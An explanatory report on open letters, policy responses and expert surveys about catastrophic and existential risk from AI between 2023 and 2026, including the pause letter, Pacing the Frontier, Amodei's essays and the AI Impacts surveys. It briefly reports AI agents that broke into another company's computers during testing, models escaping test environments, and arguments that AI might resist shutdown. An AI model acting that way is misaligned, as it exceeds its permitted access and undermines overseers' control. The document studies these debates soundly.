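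| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it | Loss of control, disempowerment, lost livelihoods | Over 50,000 |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | The U.S. government supports international work on tools for slowing AI development | Loss of control | 1,134 at launch |

### Who signed what

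The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed, as did Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Pranksters added some of the early names, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter's premise.

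Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, contacted the first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed the letter. Many people had taken it as a prediction of doom, but relatively few of the signatories who answered saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many doubted that the labs would pause at all, and some just wanted companies to be more careful.

The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, avoided arguments over policy by asking people to sign a single sentence. Signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind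 and Anthropic. Politicians, philosophers and a pop singer also signed, but most of the signatories were AI researchers and executives. The sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it whether they feared terrorists with an engineered virus or an AI beyond human control.

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Red Lines call at the United Nations. Its signatories included former heads of state, an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's head of information security. They listed engineered pandemics, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights abuses among their concerns, but left governments to decide where to draw the lines. The organisers suggested limits such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and banning systems that copy themselves without permission.

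A month later the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which AI Safety Newsletter described as the work of a bipartisan coalition. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. This was the least technical of the five lists of signatories. The statement also gave non-specialists a formal role by requiring public support as well as scientific consensus before its proposed ban on superintelligence could be lifted. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) extended the coalition to organisations that have little to do with AI research, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

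Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign Pacing the Frontier. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would automate AI research and that its capabilities would then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked for the means to slow down, because no company or country could safely do so alone, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

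### What signatures can show

A famous name on a letter shows that a view has become respectable. In 2014 an AI researcher who talked about human extinction could expect jokes about killer robots, but by June 2023 the same researcher could point to the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives. Staff at AI companies also found it easier to speak. The Hill reported that in 2024 only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public, and six of them withheld their names. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from discussing risks with anyone but their employers. Two years later, the Pacing the Frontier list had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, according to a copy akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day.

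The 2026 signatories, however, had much less to fear from their employers than whistleblowers do, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Signatures are poor evidence of how common a view is. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories at each company by the number of its employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI, 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind and 4 percent for the three together. Those employees include lawyers and salespeople, so the share among researchers is probably higher. If a third of the staff did technical work and only they signed, about 12 percent of the technical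 staff signed. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or thought it too weak.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, thought the letter too weak. He objected that "address emerging risks" could refer either to today's models breaking out of their test environments or to machines replacing humanity, and that readers would assume the first while many signatories meant the second. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatories. The number of people who sign a letter therefore depends partly on how much its drafters are willing to leave out.

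The demands also affect who signs. Amodei signed the extinction statement and Pacing the Frontier, neither of which would have required Anthropic to stop any of its work. He did not sign the pause letter or the Statement on Superintelligence, which would have required the company to stop some of it.

### The charge of distraction

The pause letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in its first footnote, and Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors objected within days. They said the letter's imagined "digital minds" drew attention away from companies that were already taking people's data, exploiting the workers who label it, filling the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought it blamed the wrong party, because people who believe the danger comes from a machine with a mind of its own may forget to ask who built it and who profits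 from it. They wanted more regulation, starting with laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true, but a parliamentary committee or a newspaper's front page can cover fewer issues at a time. An experiment has since found no sign that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms, which counts against the first complaint. It doesn't address the second, because a reader can still worry about discrimination while being confused about whom to hold responsible.

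In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites over the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch. In the second half of that period, coverage of AI grew tenfold, linked AI more closely with danger, and focused increasingly on experts and political leaders. This gives some support to the critics' worry about who was setting the terms of the debate. But the study stops in mid-2023, and because total coverage grew tenfold, it can't show that articles about extinction replaced articles about discrimination.

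### LeCun and the "normal technology" argument

LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the warnings rest on a misunderstanding of AI. He argues that language models lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also does not think intelligence brings a wish to dominate, since engineers will choose future systems' goals. He has compared regulating superintelligence now to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before the jet engine existed.

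LeCun's opponents have answered his point about domination with Bostrom's argument that a machine could resist shutdown without wanting to dominate anyone. The airliner comparison is weak because aviation became safe through the study of many crashes, and humanity might not survive a loss of control over AI to study it. LeCun's doubts about language models may still prove right, but they offer limited reassurance about present systems, because the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers in July 2026 did not need human-level intelligence to do it.

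*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most complete alternative to the view in the letters. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually and remain in charge of it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

They first separate three things that happen at different speeds. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and organisations change how they work to use the products. The last step takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, and a hospital or a power company has even more reason to move slowly. A large improvement in a model's test scores therefore doesn't mean an equally large change in its effects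 on the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, more than intelligence, makes something dangerous, and that people can limit how much power an AI system receives. Engineers can already do this with systems they don't fully trust by restricting access, monitoring activity, installing circuit breakers and requiring human approval. They object that the paperclip story requires somebody to give vast power to a machine that misunderstands instructions by taking them too literally, when such a machine would have failed at much smaller jobs first. They also think markets encourage caution, as with self-driving cars, where Waymo prospered while less careful rivals gave up.

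"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider that scans for suspicious links often can. The paper also opposes restricting powerful models to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave a society that relied on the restriction badly exposed when a model leaked. It favours resilience, which includes better cyber defences, incident reporting and stronger institutions. Its greatest concerns are in the third family of risks, such as inequality and concentrated power.

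Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in July 2025. They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their employers. More importantly, they argued, an AI company can use AI for AI research without waiting for hospitals to reorganise. If that research produces far more capable systems within a few years, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because they expect progress to depend on slow feedback from real-world use.

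The July incident supports both sides of the argument. The agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them, so slow diffusion did not prevent it. But a better-isolated test environment, the sort of ordinary engineering remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might well have stopped them.

### September 2026

Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its work, as *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported. On 12 September his chief executive, Amodei, partly agreed with him. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) listed dangers from all three families: loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. But the two developments that had changed Amodei's mind both concerned control. AI had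 begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the July agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because competition law might forbid such a deal. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei also said that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act in the world. Studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like doing "experiments on bacteria" to learn about human psychology.

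His rivals replied the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed before lunch was over, and in the evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. In July, Hassabis had already proposed an industry standards body that could test models before release and eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed Pacing the Frontier seven weeks earlier, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

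Trump refused. He called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay and said "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance, in a passage that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

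The New Indian Express uses a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to explain why such remarks matter. Two players decide whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. A very large advantage for the winner leaves little room for an agreement that both would rationally keep. Trump and Bessent were in effect treating that advantage as the largest possible. Amodei was mainly arguing about the harm from losing control, though he too wanted to keep America's lead. Even a willing government would have to find a way to check compliance. Amodei took the Cold War limits on missiles as his precedent, but satellites can count missiles, while nobody outside a data centre can see whether its computers are training a new model or answering users' questions.

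Other politicians thought Amodei had asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders had called on 3 September for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and on 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar published their bill. It would prohibit any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, and halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* calls the "corporate death penalty". Some technologists supported even these measures. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe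 was the most likely outcome on the current path.

Sanders slightly overstated his evidence. In a post quoted by NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), he cited a July warning from "more than 1000 scientists" at the top AI companies, using the words of Pacing the Frontier. Its signatories were employees, but not all were scientists, and they had asked for the ability to slow down, which is much less than a ban.

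By this point the two sides no longer divided by profession. Hinton, Amodei and Scholz wanted more restraint, and so did Sanders, Bannon and the teachers' union, though they disagreed about how much. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor opposed many of the proposed restrictions, while Trump and his former AI adviser David Sacks resisted a government-led slowdown for different reasons.

### Whose interest a slowdown serves

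Critics suspected companies of exaggerating the danger for profit before Amodei's essay appeared. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI under the control of a few firms, and Andrew Ng said that large companies were using the fear of extinction to suppress open-source competitors. In 2026 Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that refusing would expose a "bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, typically by making them too expensive for newcomers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel in an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. A few days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had suggested that AI labs talk up security problems to sell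 security products.

This criticism has some merit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the race it wanted to slow. The leading company loses least when everyone slows down. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, adds that start-ups would struggle to afford the new rules, and that Anthropic was paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That much money gives Accenture a reason to be lenient.

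The accusers also have commercial interests. Gomez sells AI models, and Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown. Sacks also did not address the employees' reason for wanting government involved, which is that a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Altman partly accepted Sacks's challenge anyway, and said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for about two weeks and put off its stock market listing for the year. It gave something up by taking these steps, though two weeks is short and the company chose the length itself.

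Commercial motive also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Altman gave his 2015 warning before he co-founded OpenAI, and Hinton gave up a job at Google. Self-interest better explains which remedies executives prefer. Amodei's plan combines limits on everyone's pace of development with export controls against China and permission to coordinate with competitors, all of which would suit an American market leader whether or not the danger is real. Karpf sensibly concludes that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself. Sacks starts from a similar distrust but concludes that government should stay out of the way, so the charge of self-interest doesn't settle the argument in favor of either of them.

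### October and November 2026

The letters that followed were more specific. In October a group of scientists that included Hinton, Bengio and Russell called for companies to keep AI models with hacking skills physically disconnected from the internet by default. They also called for compulsory reports of every escape, and for an international body that would set containment standards and eventually publish the reports. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, while NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200, probably because names were still arriving. The letter addresses unintended behaviour of a kind that had already happened, so people could sign it without believing in superintelligence, and a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it.

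Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. Whether care can make the risks that small is the main disagreement between Amodei and those who want a ban. Slowing down gives developers time to be careful, but if care can't make superintelligence safe, the delay only postpones the disaster.

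Later that month the head of Meta said that superintelligence "is arriving". In response, a congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is many times the 4 percent of staff who signed in July, although the survey reached different people and signing a public letter takes more commitment than answering a survey.

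## Surveys of AI researchers and risk specialists

Surveys can reach researchers who would never sign an open letter, but only if they respond. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop. She and her colleagues asked published AI researchers almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts published the fourth set of results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers predate the July 2026 break-in and most of the open letters.

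### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on where they have published, not on their fame or opinions. For the first two surveys, it wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Invited | Answers analysed | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even chance of machines beating people at every task |
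|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 1,600 | 352 | 21% | 5% | By 2061 |
| 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 5% | By 2059 |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | By 2047 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | By 2042 |

The fourth survey drew 2,052 replies, but the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The organisers also think the sample has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The series therefore provides little evidence about the views of the kind of people who signed Pacing the Frontier.

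The 2016 survey covered extinction only as part of a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would one day exist and divided a probability of 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The first median in the table is for the "extremely bad" outcome.

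In 2022 AI Impacts kept that question and also asked directly for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so an answer of 10 percent doesn't mean a 10 percent chance that everyone dies.

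Each respondent now sees one of three versions of the direct question, chosen at random. The second version names a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third sets a limit of 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 10 percent for the version about control and 5 percent for the other two. These results are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but random groups this large should hold much the same views. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

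The forecasts of timing have a similar flaw. In the fourth survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* by 2042, but every *occupation* only by 2098, even though occupations are made of tasks. The team that ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. Because the answers are so sensitive to wording, the surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously but poor evidence about whether they put it at 5 percent or 10.

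### Why the mean is higher than the median

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general version of the extinction question. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 percent. The answer of 80 makes up almost half of that total, and without it the mean drops to 9.2 percent while the median stays at 5. Nobody can answer less than zero, so no low answer can offset the 80.

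Journalists sometimes confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" in 2023 was 5 percent, which is less than a third of the actual mean.

Between the last two surveys, the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. In the example, if the two researchers who said 5 percent had said 10 instead, the median would have doubled and the mean would have risen by one percentage point. People prefer round numbers, so a median tends to stay at one round number and then jump to the next. According to the paper that IFLScience quotes, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave a chance of about 10 percent or more. In the fourth survey the share was 51 percent across all three versions, so a fairly small shift past the halfway mark was enough to double the median.

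The median and the mean suit different purposes. The median describes a typical researcher, and a few extreme answers can't move it. The mean takes account of how strongly the worried researchers feel, so it is closer to what a minister would want if they trusted every researcher equally and needed one number for a decision. Many comparisons between groups use a different average for each group, though they should use the same one for both.

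### Does the question produce the answer?

The 2023 results made headlines around the world, and critical articles followed, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some critics object to asking for a probability at all. They argue that people who have never wondered whether AI might end humanity have to make up a number, and that a scientist may write 5 percent to mean "probably not" because zero sounds dogmatic. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 reply to her critics, describes a version of this worry, that people unused to small probabilities may write 5 percent when they mean something like 0.01 percent.

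When University College London researchers let AI researchers state their main concern in their own words, only 3 percent named existential risk, as Portfolio notes. The question measured which risks come to mind, so the result doesn't contradict Grace's medians, but it suggests that many of Grace's respondents were thinking about extinction because she had asked them to.

Published estimates may also influence later answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes putting Grace's question to 241 language models and warns that their answers probably echo expert polls in their training data. Human researchers who answered in December 2024 could likewise have seen eleven months of news reports that AI researchers put the chance at 5 percent.

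Grace argues that the forecasts are worth having for two reasons, though she doesn't claim they are reliable. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk, which had often been denied. Second, governments have to act on some view of the future whenever they regulate a technology or leave it alone, and a large number of informed guesses is often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The first argument is stronger because it requires only that researchers answered sincerely. The second also requires that knowing how to train a model helps people foresee how models will affect the world, which is doubtful.

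Another criticism is that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who did. A reader called lilly suggested this in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). Grace replied that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. If extinction questions put sceptics off, more of them should have quit when they reached one.

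Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent. Enthusiasm for AI safety is unlikely to have drawn these people to the survey, so this is a good answer to Lilly. But it also makes the first criticism harder to dismiss, because if people who have barely thought about the subject give the same median answer as everyone else, that answer may not reflect much thought.

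Non-response could still have biased the results, in more than one direction. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part in 2023, and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, but gave higher chances of extinction. Grace found a few researchers who had refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10 percent of those who didn't respond.

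In the fourth survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question gave a probability of at least 10 percent. That is about 760 published AI researchers, and bias of this kind cannot change that count, however unconcerned the other 18,000 may be.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Grace's surveys don't explain why researchers disagree. Field (2025) tried to find out why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical terms. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and engineering research than the best human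 scientists.

Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two sets. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Samuel and Wiener had much the same disagreement in 1960.

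Each view is a set of opinions that tend to go together, and many people don't fit either. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. That is reasonable, since a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth worrying about. One respondent thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations rather than an evil AI, an opinion that fits neither view.

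Professional groups differed more clearly. The table gives their average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
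| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The third row may partly explain the first. An academic who thinks current methods will never produce AGI has less reason to fear it, even if she accepts that AGI would be dangerous. The safety researchers' column deserves little weight, however, because it probably describes only seven people (every average in it is a multiple of one seventh), and Field recruited most of them through a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI risk that he was also taking part in.

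Respondents who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself. Only 21 percent of respondents knew this term well or fairly well. (Field's abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the term better were less inclined to think that others overstated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

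Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. He may be right about some people, but it could also be that people who are already worried are more likely to read the arguments. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and most chose that work because they were already concerned. LeCun, however, knows the arguments very well and rejects them.

Field's own experiment gives little support to his explanation that unfamiliarity caused the scepticism. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: an extract from Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, part of Bill Joy's essay, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI. If Field were right, the first three should have increased concern. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but too little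 to distinguish from chance. By that stage 87 people remained, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading an extract for less than five minutes also does little to familiarise someone with a subject.

### The 272-expert Delphi study

AI-risk specialists worry about many outcomes besides extinction. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts, only some of them AI researchers, to compare 24 risks in three rounds of anonymous ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the ratings.

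For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. They did this first for a business-as-usual scenario with no new safety measures. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information.

All three families of risk appear in that list. Weapons and cyberattacks are forms of misuse, and concentrated power is a form of societal disruption. "False information" here means falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation has its own entry. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. This breadth gave it an advantage over narrower categories, and it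 came joint first with competitive dynamics, the danger that companies or states in a race will release unsafe systems.

The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance. They put 18 of the 24 risks above 10 percent. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective safety measures, they still put five risks above 10 percent and none below 5 percent.

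These numbers are much higher than the median of 5 or 10 percent for extinction with no deadline, mostly because "catastrophic" covers more than extinction. Saeri and colleagues' definition included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on the scale of civilisation to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005. A computer worm that stopped card payments across Europe and America for a few weeks might cost as much without killing many people.

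The threshold for the highest level of harm is also inconsistent, because it treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match across types of harm and that experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify. If experts concentrated on money, they were assessing a much less severe harm than the headline suggests. The published scale also has a gap, because the second-highest level stops at $10 billion and the highest starts at $100 billion.

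Extinction would mean about eight billion deaths, 8,000 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million. Grey and Segerie use a threshold between these, calling a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament that put the probability of extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. An expert could easily accept that estimate and also put the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 2030 at 21.5 percent. The second figure is seven times higher, but it is for a far less severe outcome, so it doesn't imply greater pessimism.

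The averages differ too. The Delphi figures are means, so the right comparison from Grace's fourth survey is 18.3 percent, not 10.

The scale may have pushed the probabilities up. People who are unsure tend to spread their probability fairly evenly over the categories they are offered, and someone with no idea who did this over five levels would put 20 percent on the worst one. The combined figures also look high. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. The risks are not independent, since a single AI-designed virus could count under several headings, so the experts' answers need not imply a chance that high, but probably few of them checked what their answers implied in combination.

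MIT argues that most systems of risk governance would consider a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. Whether they would depends on how large a loss counts as a catastrophe. The claim holds for a million deaths, but insurers routinely cover a 10 percent chance of a hurricane-sized loss.

The study's rankings are more trustworthy than its probabilities, because the experts rated every risk on the same flawed scale. They placed national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI, along with information and finance. One expert pointed out that national security is exposed both as a target for attacks and as a place where an AI failure could set off an international crisis.

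Even after three rounds in which they could read each other's reasons, the experts disagreed widely about which risks concerned them most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8 percent put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, more than chose any other risk. Power centralisation followed with 23.5 percent. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent on average, so the most popular choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

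### How much technologists disagree

Technologists disagree widely about existential risk. In 2022 a quarter of Grace's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and almost half put it at 10 percent or more. In the fourth survey 26 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25 percent or more. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance at 99 percent, and LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

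Specialists in AI risk are more worried than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People rarely devote a career to a danger they consider negligible, so this group's estimates would probably be high whether or not they are right.

Many AI researchers see both very good and very bad outcomes as possible, so the field doesn't divide neatly into "doomers" and "optimists". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most of the pessimists likewise gave some chance to an extremely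 good outcome.

Researchers agree more about nearer dangers. Portfolio reports that in the fourth survey, 83 percent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern over the next thirty years about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. About 70 percent were as concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, but only 46 percent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. More of these researchers worried about misuse and societal disruption than about loss of control, although half gave extinction or disempowerment at least a one-in-ten chance.

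Seventy-two percent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. When asked what speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster progress, 29 percent the current pace, and 34 percent slower progress. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

The AAAI, the scientific society whose 2009 panel had been sceptical about loss of control, surveyed 475 people in the field for a report published in March 2025. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems, but 77 percent put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. Doubts about scaling may help explain the opposition to a halt, since a ban on something that current methods are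 unlikely to produce would seem premature and harmful.

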